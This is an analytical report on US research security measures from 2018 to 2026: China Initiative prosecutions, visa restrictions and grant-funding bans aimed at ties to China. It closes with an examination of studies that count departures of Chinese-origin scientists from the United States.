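# US research security measures and the departure of Chinese-origin AI scientists

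## The China Initiative and the prosecution of university scientists, 2018 to 2022

Research security measures are meant to stop foreign governments from taking or misusing research, data and know-how. Since 2018, US measures have focused mainly on the Chinese state and have taken the form of prosecutions, visa refusals and conditions on research funding. They largely affect Chinese-origin scientists, meaning people born in China or of Chinese descent, whatever their citizenship. American science depends unusually heavily on this group. Students from China earned 17% of the doctorates in science and engineering that US universities awarded in 2020, and about 87% of such graduates planned to stay in the country. AI research depends on them more than most fields do. A measure that drives these scientists away therefore harms American research, and that harm has to be weighed against whatever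 the measure protects.

### Talent programmes and disclosure rules

The Chinese government has long sought to bring some of these scientists back, full-time or part-time, mainly through talent programmes that pay researchers abroad to work in China. The best known was the Thousand Talents Plan; the Ministry of Education sponsored another, the Changjiang Scholar programme. The terms could be generous. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, signed a three-year Thousand Talents contract with Wuhan University of Technology in 2012. It entitled him to as much as $50,000 a month, living expenses of up to $150,000 and about $1.5 million for joint research, according to the IRS's *Former Harvard University professor sentenced for lying about his affiliation* (2023). Joining such a programme was legal, but hiding it from an American funder could be a crime.

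Disclosure rules require applicants for federal research grants to report their foreign posts, funding and contracts. Agencies use this information to judge whether a researcher has time for the proposed work and whether somebody else is already paying for it. Lauer (2021), in *Foreign Interference in National Institutes of Health Funding and Grant Making Processes*, wrote that undisclosed foreign support had led the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to make ill-informed decisions and in some cases to fund duplicate projects. This concern about public money applies to undisclosed support from any foreign country.

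China pursues military-civil fusion, a policy of sharing technology between civilian institutions and the armed forces, so American officials could not assume that knowledge carried to a Chinese university would stay there. They also worried about people who were not spies in the ordinary sense. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Session's China Initiative Fact Sheet* (2018) calls them "non-traditional collectors" and gives researchers in laboratories and universities as examples.

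### From trade secrets to grant forms

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018. He put John Demers, the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, in charge of a group that included a senior FBI executive and five US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors of their districts. Sessions set ten goals. The first was to find important trade-secret cases and give them enough resources. Others concerned unregistered foreign agents, foreign investment, supply chains and bribery by Chinese companies. Two goals dealt with universities, calling for an enforcement strategy for "non-traditional collectors" and a campaign to educate colleges about Chinese influence on campus, but none of the ten mentioned grant applications.

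Cases over undisclosed ties to China became central to the initiative. Economic espionage is hard to prove against academics because most of their work is meant for publication, whereas an omission from a form can be shown from documents. According to Thomas's *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative* (2021), the Justice Department argued that concealed ties reflected a systematic Chinese effort to exploit the American research system, even where nobody had stolen anything.

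A prosecution could begin with an omission on a university form. Universities asked their staff each year about outside jobs and income, and drew on the answers when preparing grant proposals. A professor with a post in China might leave that section blank, and the university would then send a proposal to a federal agency, which funded it. If someone later noticed the Chinese post, perhaps in a contract or in the affiliation listed on a published paper, prosecutors could charge the professor under the false-statements statute, a broad law against lying about matters within a federal agency's jurisdiction. If money had changed hands, they could add wire fraud, on the theory that the professor had used electronic communications in a scheme to get a grant, or even a salary, by deception.

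To prove a false statement charge, the government must show that the defendant knowingly and willfully made a false statement in a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The statement must also be material, meaning capable of influencing a decision that the agency has to make. Wire fraud requires an intent to deceive and an attempt to deprive the victim of money or property. Most of the well-known university cases failed on one of these elements.

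### Four prosecutions

In 2018 the FBI began investigating Anming Hu, a nanotechnologist at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, on suspicion of economic espionage and secret membership of the Thousand Talents Plan. Both suspicions proved unfounded. Hu had contracts with the Beijing University of Technology that paid about $4,700 a month, depending on the time he worked. Congress had for a decade barred NASA from spending money on collaboration with China or Chinese-owned companies, and prosecutors charged that Hu hid the Beijing job to obtain NASA funds for which he might otherwise have been ineligible.

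A jury failed to agree in June 2021, and in September Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu on every count. The university's disclosure form gave payments above $10,000 as an example of what to report, so Hu could plausibly have thought that he did not need to report smaller sums. He had also told his contacts at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory about his Chinese collaborations. They and university officials deleted the references from his application and explained that the collaborations would break NASA's rules. This suggests that Hu knew about the restriction, but also that he did not plan to conceal the collaborations. Some documents he received suggested that the restriction did not cover faculty. On the fraud charges, Varlan held that NASA had lost no property, since Hu had done the research it paid for. The university had dismissed Hu in October 2020 because, as a Canadian citizen under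 indictment, he could not renew his permission to work. It later offered to reinstate him.

Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on 14 January 2021. Prosecutors accused him of wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement in a tax return, but dropped all the charges a year later, before trial. Rollins (2022), in *Statement from U.S. Attorney Rachael S. Rollins on the Dismissal*, explained that her office could no longer meet its burden of proof because of new information about the materiality of the alleged omissions. Tucker (2022), in *U.S. drops name of Trump's 'China Initiative' counter-espionage effort after criticism*, reported that the information came from the Department of Energy, which had funded Chen, and suggested that he had not been required to disclose certain things.

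Feng "Franklin" Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, spent the longest in the courts. His case began when a visiting scholar, in a dispute over authorship, demanded $300,000 from him and, when he ignored her, told the FBI he was a spy. Agents found no espionage, but learned that he had won a Changjiang professorship and exchanged drafts of a five-year, full-time contract with Fuzhou University without telling Kansas. He had also asked a colleague about splitting his time between two universities, falsely saying that the other one was in Germany. The government produced no direct evidence that he and Fuzhou completed the contract, but it charged him with seven counts of wire fraud and three of making false statements.

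None of the ten counts against Tao led to a lasting conviction. Prosecutors dropped two before the trial in March 2022. The jury acquitted Tao on four and convicted him on four, but the trial judge overturned the three fraud convictions because the government had not proved a scheme to take money or property. The remaining conviction concerned the blank disclosure section of an annual form that Tao gave to the University of Kansas in September 2018. On 11 July 2024 a federal appeals court reversed it and ordered an acquittal. Writing for the majority in *United States of America v. Feng Tao*, Judge Moritz (2024) assumed that the statement was false. But the agencies had received and funded both of Tao's proposals before he submitted the form, and Kansas sent them none afterwards, so the form could not have influenced a funding decision. A dissenting judge thought it enough that agencies would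 want such information when they award grants. By the court's account, Tao did conceal his dealings from his employer, but the government had not shown that this was a federal crime.

Lieber's conviction, by contrast, stood. He is the only one of the four men who is not of Chinese origin. In April 2018 he told Defense Department investigators that nobody had ever asked him to join the Thousand Talents Plan, and in January 2019 he caused Harvard to tell NIH that he had never taken part. He had in fact signed a contract to do so. He had also hidden his Chinese income and bank account from the tax authorities. In December 2021 a jury convicted him on all six counts, two of making false statements and four of tax and bank-reporting offences, none of which depended on how to read an ambiguous form. Prosecutors asked for 90 days in prison. In April 2023 the judge imposed the two days he had already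 served, six months of home confinement, a $50,000 fine and $33,600 in restitution.

Reuters (2026) found that Lieber moved to China two years later, in April 2025, and now directs i-BRAIN, a state-funded institute in Shenzhen for brain-computer interfaces, which connect electronics to the brain and have medical and potentially military uses. He shared equipment at Harvard, but i-BRAIN has its own chip-printing machine and dedicated space in a facility with 2,000 primate cages. By August 2026 he was also a chair professor at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, called him "Exhibit A" for the weakness of American legal tools. That seems right, though it is less clear that harsher prosecution would have helped. A longer sentence would have delayed the move, but the statutes punish lying about a foreign job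 and do little to stop a scientist from using his knowledge abroad after the sentence ends.

### The record as a whole

The Justice Department never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so reporters at *MIT Technology Review* built their own database from court records and the department's announcements. In December 2021 they counted 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90% of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases, a quarter of the total, included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the law against stealing trade secrets for a competitor or a foreign power. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, partly because many cases were still open and some defendants were in China, beyond the reach of American courts. The low share of espionage charges is more significant, because Sessions had announced the programme to fight espionage.

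Scientists were much more likely to lose their jobs than to be prosecuted. Mervis's *Pall of Suspicion* (2023) describes how, from late 2018, NIH emailed some 100 institutions and asked them to investigate faculty members who might have broken its rules. These inquiries ran alongside the China Initiative. Some of the leads came from the FBI, but about half came from NIH's own staff, who compared grant documents with published papers. NIH could not bring criminal charges, but universities acted on its inquiries because it could put their grants in question.

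NIH's latest count, *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026), lists 273 cases from 2018 to June 2026 in which the agency contacted an institution. NIH opened well over half of them in the first two years. In 122 cases the scientist resigned or was dismissed, and in another 57 the institution barred the scientist from NIH grants. Three cases led to criminal convictions: those of Lieber, Xiao-Jiang Li of Emory University and Song-Guo Zheng of Ohio State University. China was the country of concern in 89% of the cases, and about three-quarters of the scientists had described themselves as Asian.

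NIH found at least one serious violation in 86% of the cases and none at all in only ten. This is the best evidence that the inquiries did not simply target innocent people. However, NIH counted any undisclosed grant, talent award, patent, equity stake or other financial conflict of interest as serious, so the figure measures how often scientists failed to report something, not how often research reached China improperly. Lauer told Congress that foreign-interference concerns involved fewer than 1% of the roughly 40,000 lead scientists whom NIH funds.

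Even a finding of non-disclosure could be disputed. Cleveland Clinic dismissed the researcher Qing Wang the day after the FBI arrested him for allegedly concealing Chinese funding. Prosecutors dropped the case in summer 2021, and his lawyer maintained that Wang had reported the money all along, in a place where NIH had not looked. The clinic later paid to settle civil allegations about undisclosed foreign support.

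### Olsen's review and the argument over it

Matthew Olsen took over the National Security Division in the autumn of 2021 and soon began a review of the China Initiative. He announced the result on 23 February 2022 in a speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022). He said the initiative was "not the right approach" and replaced it with a strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea. He believed that genuine security concerns had driven the department's actions, but said that "by grouping cases under the China Initiative rubric" it had helped to create a "harmful perception" that it applied a lower standard to conduct linked to China, or viewed people with ties to China differently. He also said he "never saw any indication, none" that bias or prejudice had shaped any decision, a remark later reprinted in the Washington Examiner's *Merrick Garland defends ending China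 Initiative while announcing Chinese espionage charges* (2022).

Olsen dropped the China Initiative name but kept China as a priority. He said the Chinese government "stands apart" among hostile states and that the department would be "relentless" against it. He also stood behind the pending academic cases, which is why Tao went on trial a month later. For universities, the test for new cases changed. Lawyers in Washington would supervise them and weigh the evidence of intent and materiality, along with any link to national or economic security, before choosing between criminal charges and civil or administrative remedies. The cases against Hu and Chen had just failed on intent and materiality. Under the new test, a scientist who voluntarily corrected an old omission and settled the matter with the funding agency would have a good argument against prosecution.

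In September 2021, 177 members of the Stanford faculty asked the attorney general, Merrick Garland, to end the China Initiative. Jim Gates, the president of the American Physical Society, wrote that some universities were advising professors to stop working with Chinese colleagues just to avoid scrutiny. Researchers have since used surveys of scientists and counts of departures to try to measure this chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activity for fear of investigation. Representative Judy Chu, who chaired the Congressional Asian Pacific American Caucus, said that the initiative had ruined careers and reinforced stereotypes.

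The charge of profiling is harder to settle than the charge of weak cases. A programme about China, in which talent schemes recruited mostly people from China, would produce a large majority of Chinese-origin defendants even if every investigator were fair. Showing bias would require knowing how the government treated other scientists who made similar omissions about jobs in other countries, and the case counts do not include that comparison. Olsen's assurance rests on a review of his department's decisions, but bias may enter earlier, in who attracts a tip or an investigation. A disgruntled colleague prompted the FBI to investigate Tao by inventing a story of Chinese espionage, which she told him "was a popular topic these days with the FBI". In Hu's case the lead agent admitted that he knew little about grants or university conflict-of-interest rules.

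Defenders of the programme pointed to theft that nobody seriously disputes. The Justice Department had long stated that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. Olsen himself cited four recent espionage prosecutions involving China and the theft of semiconductor technology. Christopher Wray, the FBI director, said in early 2022 that the bureau had more than 2,000 active investigations into Chinese attempts to steal American information and technology, and opened a new one every 12 hours. The Washington Examiner's *Biden DOJ scuttles Trump's China crackdown amid criticism from the Left* (2022) contrasted these figures with Olsen's decision, though open investigations are not proven thefts. Some university cases had also succeeded. Zheng received 37 months in prison, and Simon Saw-Teong Ang, a former University of Arkansas professor,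 pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about patents in China one day after prosecutors dropped their case against Chen.

Supporters and critics of the China Initiative were largely talking about different cases. The strongest evidence of theft concerned companies, hackers and intelligence officers, whom the Justice Department could pursue with or without the Initiative's label. The failed cases were concentrated among professors, whom the government had mostly tried to prove were dishonest on forms. Espionage prosecutions continued after the department dropped the label. In October 2022 Attorney General Merrick Garland announced charges against 13 people, including Chinese intelligence officers, and cited the cases as proof that the department's focus had not changed. Republicans in Congress were unpersuaded and pressed for a law to bring the programme back as the "CCP Initiative", after the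 Chinese Communist Party.

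## Visa limits and funding rules, 2020 to 2026

While the Justice Department was prosecuting professors, other parts of the government limited who could come to the United States for research and who could receive federal money for it. These measures require much less proof than prosecutions do. A consular officer can refuse a visa without showing that the applicant did anything wrong, and an agency can turn down a proposal because of the applicant's co-authors.

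### Proclamation 10043

President Donald Trump signed Proclamation 10043 on 29 May 2020. Its preamble is about graduate students and researchers with links to the Chinese armed forces, but the rule that follows covers a wider group. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Proclamation 10043* (2020), the bar applies to a person who meets five conditions:

1. The person is a Chinese national.
2. The person wants to enter on an F (student) or J (exchange) visa to study or do research.
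3. The study or research is above undergraduate level.
4. The person has a tie to an entity in China that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion. Current funding counts, and so does any present or past job, study or research there.
5. The person's field could contribute to military-civil fusion.

The fourth condition has no time limit, so a degree finished ten years earlier counts. The fifth lets officials exempt people whose fields they consider harmless. The government published neither the entities nor the fields, so applicants cannot check in advance whether they will pass. Boston University's *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US* noted reports from students that consular officers might be refusing people because of where they earned their first degree.

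A Chinese doctoral student in AI at an American university might have an F visa and a first degree from Beihang University in Beijing, which has close ties to the Chinese defence industry and to which the Commerce Department restricts exports. Since 2018, the State Department has often limited Chinese graduate students in sensitive fields to visas valid for one year. If her visa expires, she can stay as long as she is properly enrolled, because a visa governs entry, but she needs a new one to return from a trip home.

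The student clearly meets the first three conditions. The outcome depends on whether the consular officer counts Beihang as a supporter of military-civil fusion and AI as a sensitive field, and the officer will probably do both. The test does not consider whether she ever did military work. If the officer refuses her a visa, she has no ordinary right of appeal, and her thesis and laboratory place are still in the United States. She would be safest staying there until she graduates.

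The proclamation exempts green card holders and spouses of American citizens. It also does not cover H-1B work visas, so someone barred from entering on a student visa could enter on an H-1B with the same knowledge. This makes it an odd barrier to technology transfer, because it stops people at the start of their training more reliably than people who already have the expertise.

The State Department said in September 2020 that it had revoked about 1,000 visas under the proclamation, which allows action against people already in the country. In fiscal 2021, consular officers refused 1,964 applications under it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had estimated that the rule could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year. The number of refusals may be lower than that estimate because American consulates in China were closed to most students until May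 2021, or because officers applied the rule more narrowly than the center assumed. The count also excludes people who did not apply because they expected a refusal.

The Association of American Universities joined 40 other associations in asking the State Department for a briefing, citing reports that officers were applying the proclamation very broadly and delaying students' careers. President Joe Biden nevertheless kept the proclamation, which remains in force until a president ends it.

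### Visa policy since 2025

On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. The policy could have affected many more people than Proclamation 10043, since party membership is common in China and Rubio did not define a critical field. Trump softened the policy within two weeks, saying after trade talks with China in June that Chinese students were welcome. In August he spoke of admitting 600,000 of them, more than twice the number then enrolled, but these remarks did not change the proclamation.

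Student visas issued to Chinese nationals fell 34%, from 61,075 in 2024 to 40,034, according to a count quoted in LaChance (2026), *Student Visas From China and India Cut in Half Under Trump*. Research security cannot explain the whole decline, because visas for Indian students also fell steeply and no comparable security rule applies to them. In the spring of 2025, the State Department stopped scheduling new student visa interviews for three weeks, then began vetting the social media of applicants of all nationalities. By October 2026 it had revoked more than 300,000 visas in Trump's second term, according to CNA's *Trump administration says it has revoked over 300,000 visas* (2026). That total also covers all nationalities and does not show how many Chinese researchers lost their visas.

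Two further changes affect Chinese researchers without being aimed at them. In July 2026 the administration limited student visas to four years (CNA, *US limits stays of students, journalists*, 2026). Students could previously stay until their course ended. Many doctorates take more than four years, so many doctoral students will need a second government decision partway through the degree. The administration defended the changes as a way to fight visa fraud and strengthen national security, while legal experts condemned them (Quaggin, *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students*, 2026).

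The other change was to the H-1B visa, which many foreign graduates use for their first permanent job. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country, for an initial 12 months. He said the fee was mainly meant to protect American workers from cheaper labour. Immigration officials later said it did not apply to students who moved to an H-1B from inside the United States. This gave Chinese graduates of American universities another reason not to leave the country between finishing a degree and starting a job. The fee was a heavier burden on universities that wanted to hire postdoctoral researchers directly from China.

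### Disclosure and talent programmes

The rules on research money changed more gradually. In January 2021, in the last week of his first term, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, ordering funding agencies to ask researchers for the same information in the same way. Biden's science office published detailed guidance a year later. Researchers who lead federally funded work must report every academic or professional position, paid or unpaid, at home or abroad. They must also report all other support for their research, including in-kind help such as laboratory space or staff, and any participation in a foreign government's talent programme. Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must run a research security programme that includes training and checks on foreign travel.

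The standard removed much of the ambiguity that had helped defendants such as Anming Hu. Under it, Hu would have had to report his Beijing post even if it had been unpaid.

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 added a ban on members of a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" serving as senior members of federally funded projects, even if they disclose the tie. To meet the definition, a programme's sponsor must be in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or be an institution or programme that the government has listed. The arrangement must also offer some benefit in return for objectionable conduct, such as passing on intellectual property without permission, recruiting other scientists, hiding the contract from an employer, or accepting a contract that is nearly impossible to leave. Ordinary exchange, such as giving a conference talk, does not count by itself. Researchers certify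 when they apply for a grant, and each year while it lasts, that they are not in such a programme.

Universities broadly accepted both measures. The measures cover a researcher's own commitments, which the researcher knows, and the definition of a malign programme depends on specific contract terms. The later rules depend on who the researcher's partners are.

### From risk review to outright bans

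The Defense Department began reviewing fundamental research proposals under a common policy in 2023. Fundamental research is unclassified work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Reviewers used a matrix that sorted a researcher's foreign ties by seriousness. Some ties ruled out funding, while others required mitigation, such as extra training, giving up a foreign post or replacing a team member. Reviewers also used the department's list of foreign institutions that it considers a threat to American research, known as the "1286 list" after the section of the 2018 defence law that called for it.

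Prohibition has replaced this case-by-case approach. Congress barred Defense Department money from universities that conduct fundamental research with institutions on the 1286 list in the fiscal 2025 defence law, according to AAU. The department then tightened its own rules in a January 2026 memo, reported in AIP's *The Week of Jan 12, 2026* (2026), and in a new matrix on 9 March. Northwestern University's *Department of Defense Issues Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research* told faculty that their eligibility could now depend on whom they had published with in the past five years, checked against a larger set of government lists. According to Washburn (2026), in *DoD, NSF update policies on restricted entities*, the department will not fund fundamental research that involves a listed entity as a partner or uses its equipment.

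The five-year period matters because researchers cannot undo a publication. Someone who wrote a paper with a colleague at a Chinese university in 2022, when the collaboration was allowed, may have to explain it in a 2026 proposal.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research in most fields outside medicine, followed on 8 July 2026, announcing that its money could no longer support work with entities on 12 government lists. Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* explains that senior researchers will also have to give up any post at a listed entity, and any research support from one, while the NSF grant lasts. They and their university must certify this when they submit a proposal. The ban also covers work with the entities' employees on NSF-funded projects, according to the University of Rochester's *NSF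 Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities*. If a Chinese postdoctoral researcher goes home to work at a listed university, the researcher's old laboratory could therefore be unable to work with them on an NSF project.

The lists cover nearly all Chinese research institutions, according to reporting in *Science* quoted in SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*. NSF planned to apply the ban from fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference* reported that the policy still had to undergo public comment, but the University of South Alabama's *Research Security* page told staff that NSF had already begun incorporating the restrictions. In late 2026, it was prudent to write proposals as if the ban were already in force.

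Meanwhile, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, reviewed existing partnerships. In July 2026 it published a new 1286 list of 130 institutions, most of them Chinese. In August it gave 30 universities two weeks to review their foreign partnerships and end any problematic ones, or risk losing funding. Hollingsworth (2026), in *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*, reported that the 30 included Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. She said most of the council's members had moved away from listed partners years earlier, and she feared universities would be blamed for partnerships older than the list.

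The department declared success on 19 October. All 30 universities had dealt with their ties to listed institutions, according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026), and the audits had produced more than 80 "termination-related actions". Some were precautionary and involved entities not on the list. The threat to funding worked quickly, but the number of actions does not measure how much sensitive research, if any, had been reaching China through the partnerships.

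### The case for and against a general ban

Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants Congress to impose one standard on every agency. He argues that taxpayers should not pay for research that helps the Chinese armed forces, and that a university the government considers too dangerous to receive American exports should not be a partner in American-funded science. In September 2025 his committee supported this argument with a report that counted about 1,400 papers from the previous two years in which Defense Department funding had supported work with Chinese partners. More than half involved organisations linked to China's defence research and industry. The count is good evidence that the case-by-case reviews had not stopped such collaboration. It is harder to determine how much the Chinese partners learned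 from the joint work beyond what they could have read in the papers, which were public.

Moolenaar's first attempt at a general ban was the SAFE Research Act, which the House included in its version of the fiscal 2026 defence bill. According to the University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill Is Released* (2025), the act would have barred all federal research agencies from funding people who collaborated with "foreign adversaries" or had done so in the previous five years, even if the work predated the law. Collaboration included research agreements, study abroad and taking part in conferences.

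In a letter published by AAU, university groups accepted that espionage was a real threat but called the bill "problematically broad" and duplicative. AAU and the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities had made a more specific case in October 2025. As AIP reported, they argued that project-by-project review let Americans keep working with foreign scientists in technologies where China was already ahead, and so learn what it was doing. They added that agencies were losing the staff who carried out research security policy, and that nobody had properly debated the bill. The argument about learning from China is the strongest of these because it concerns security as well as openness, though it is weaker for fields in which the United States still leads.

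Negotiators left the SAFE Research Act out of the final defence law in December 2025. This was only a partial victory for the universities, because within eight months the Defense Department and NSF had adopted much of the act's substance administratively.

In May 2026, Moolenaar introduced a successor in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (SIRA Act). It would forbid using any federal research award to collaborate with entities on more than a dozen government lists, or with individuals associated with them. Collaboration includes writing a paper together, sharing data and jointly supervising a student. Unlike its predecessor, the bill covers only activity under the federal award and does not look back at a researcher's earlier partners. Agency heads could grant waivers but would have to justify each one to Congress within 30 days.

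By mid-October 2026 the House had passed its fiscal 2027 defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). SIRA was not yet law. In a statement on the Pentagon audits, Moolenaar was still urging Congress to pass it and make the Pentagon's approach binding across the government (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026, *Moolenaar*).

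### The claim of a "China Initiative 2.0"

Criminal cases continued after policy shifted towards visas and funding. Robert Fisher, a defence lawyer and former federal prosecutor, said at an Asian American Scholar Forum panel in June 2026 that the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". Seth (2026) reported in *'China Initiative 2.0'* that Fisher saw a large rise in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China. Agents had searched some of his clients' homes and stopped others at the border, though most investigations had not led to charges.

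The best-known prosecutions involve the University of Michigan. *What Ever Happened to the Michigan Fungus Smugglers?* (Gioia, 2025) follows the first, which became public in June 2025. Prosecutors charged Yunqing Jian, a researcher at the university, and her boyfriend Zunyong Liu, who worked at a university in China, over samples of a crop fungus that customs officers had found in Liu's luggage the year before. Prosecutors called the fungus a potential agroterrorism weapon. It is already widespread in American fields, but importing it for research requires a permit, which the couple did not have. Jian pleaded guilty to smuggling and lying to investigators. At her sentencing, the prosecutor acknowledged that he had no evidence of evil intent. The judge sentenced her to the five months she had already spent in jail, and the government deported her.

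Another visiting researcher, Chengxuan Han, had mailed undeclared biological material related to roundworms to a Michigan laboratory. She pleaded no contest, was sentenced to time served, and also left the country. In November 2025 prosecutors charged three more Chinese scholars from the same laboratory. The US attorney in Detroit described a long and alarming pattern of crimes by Chinese nationals under cover of the university. But in the two cases that ended in convictions, the defendants broke import rules and lied about it, and the government did not prove that they were spying or planned to hurt anyone.

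Danhao Wang, a semiconductor researcher at Michigan, died in March 2026 shortly after federal officers questioned him. *Campus police report sheds new light on suicide* (2026), published by the World Socialist Web Site, which strongly opposes the prosecutions, linked his death to the wider campaign against Chinese researchers. The timing has alarmed Chinese scientists elsewhere but does not establish why he died.

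The administration has not announced a successor to the China Initiative. Its officials present the prosecutions as ordinary enforcement of smuggling and false-statement laws, and the funding rules as protection for taxpayers. Fisher's claim rests largely on his own caseload, and a defence lawyer naturally meets people under investigation. Without figures from the Justice Department, outsiders cannot tell how large the increase is.

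Clay Zhu, a California lawyer on the same panel, said that the authorities now preferred civil enforcement, which he described as less visible and more effective (Samson, 2026, *Trump's crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*). The new certifications make civil enforcement easier. Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* warned universities about the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. Reckless disregard for the truth counts as knowing, and the government need only show that its case is more likely true than not. A certification also goes straight to the agency before it decides on a grant, unlike the university form that failed to sustain Feng Tao's conviction.

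An agency can suspend grants without a lawsuit. In April 2026, NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, over claims that researchers had not sufficiently disclosed foreign funding (Ross 2026, *New Grant Disruptions at NSF*). A suspension stops the money at once, without the kind of jury trial that Hu and Tao had.

Some members of Congress still want to bring back the China Initiative. In September 2024, the House passed a bill to create a "CCP Initiative", but the Senate did not take it up. House Republicans then tried to revive the programme through a fiscal 2026 spending bill, but lawmakers removed the provision after 82 civil rights organisations opposed it.

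## What studies found about departures across the sciences

The prosecutions, visa refusals and funding rules gave Chinese-origin scientists reasons to leave the United States (push factors). Over the same years, China offered more research money, capable colleagues and high social prestige (pull factors). Because both grew at once, a rise in departures does not by itself show that American measures caused it. Studies use addresses on scientific papers or online CVs to infer whether scientists moved, and surveys or comparisons with other groups to infer why.

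### Counting departures

The best-known count comes from *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at Princeton, Harvard and MIT. They searched a database of more than 200 million papers for authors who had one of 832 common Chinese surnames and whose first paper listed an American address. They then counted those who later dropped their American addresses and published from another country.

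*Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary by Stanford's centre on the Chinese economy (SCCEI), reports that departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021 and totalled 19,955 over the 12 years. The share going to mainland China and Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%. More than 1,000 of those who left in 2021 were life scientists.

These shares imply that moves to China roughly quadrupled, from about 430 to 1,760 a year, while moves to other countries nearly doubled. Scientists who feel unsafe in the United States could also go to Canada or Britain, so the larger increase in moves to China suggests that pull factors mattered. But it does not rule out push factors, since people who want to leave may find it easiest to go where they have family and speak the language.

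The counting method misses people who changed their surnames, usually women after marriage, according to Xie and colleagues' *Data for "Caught in the crossfire"* (2023). It dates a departure by the first foreign paper after the last American one. Papers take time to appear, so a scientist who moved in early 2018, before the China Initiative began, might show up as a departure in 2019. The records stop in December 2021, so someone who published from Beijing that year and from an American address again in 2022 would still count as having left, which may slightly inflate the counts for the last years.

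The count also does not distinguish between a new graduate who takes a first job in Shanghai and a professor who gives up a laboratory in Boston. If American universities train more Chinese students, the number who go home will rise even if each is as likely to stay as before. *Caught in the Crossfire* acknowledged in its 2022 preprint that departures were few relative to the whole group. In 2020 alone, about 5,800 students from China earned American doctorates in science and engineering, more than twice the number of scientists at all career stages who left in 2021.

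### The 75% rise

According to Stanford's summary, departures increased by 75% after the China Initiative began. This figure has become the main statistical evidence that the programme drove scientists away, but its meaning depends on which years are being compared.

If the reported increase compares 2021 with 2018, there were about 1,500 departures in 2018. Had departures kept growing at their 2010 to 2018 rate, there would have been about 1,800 in 2021. The actual number, 2,621, would then be some 45% above the trend, which would be strong evidence of a break. However, a steady rise from 900 in 2010 to 1,500 in 2018, and then to 2,621 in 2021, adds up to only about 17,500 departures, well short of the published total. A figure of about 1,900 for 2018 fits that total much better.

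The study's supplement, which Chemistry World quotes, describes a departure rate "75% higher" in "the last three years". This appears to compare 2019 to 2021 with the years before. If so, steady growth could account for nearly all of the 75%, without a sudden rise. Suppose departures had grown by 10.2% every year, from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. The average for the last three years would then be 74% higher than the average for the first nine, and the total would be about 19,500, close to the real one. This example is an illustration and does not reconstruct the true yearly figures.

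The preprint does give a yearly series, but only for moves to China, and its counts are somewhat lower than those in the published version. In that series, moves to China rose 40% between 2018 and 2021. The table compares both sets of figures with two simple projections of the earlier trend, one that adds the same number of departures each year and one that raises departures by the same percentage each year.

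| | 2010 | 2018 | 2021 | 2021 if the yearly increase had stayed the same | 2021 if the percentage growth had stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to China, 2022 preprint | 370 | 1,062 | 1,490 | about 1,320 | about 1,580 |
| All departures, published version | 900 | about 1,940 (estimate) | 2,621 | about 2,330 | about 2,590 |

Moves to China in 2021 were either 13% above the trend or 6% below it, depending on how the trend is projected. Total departures were between 1% and 12% above their trend. Departures may have accelerated modestly, but by far less than 75%.

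The timing of departures within those three years also complicates a simple causal explanation. The Washington Times (2022), citing the preprint, reported that departures rose 23% between 2020 and 2021. If that figure applies to moves to China, those moves grew by only about 14% in total from 2018 to 2020, after growing by about 14% every year before that. Much of the rise after 2018 would then have come in one year, when some people were probably making moves that the pandemic had delayed.

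The China Initiative may still have affected departures. China largely closed its borders in 2020, and departures might have fallen well below their earlier trend without some added pressure to leave. The counts cannot show whether the Initiative had an effect because they include no comparison group of scientists who faced the same pandemic and the same offers from China but not the same investigations.

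### What scientists told the surveys

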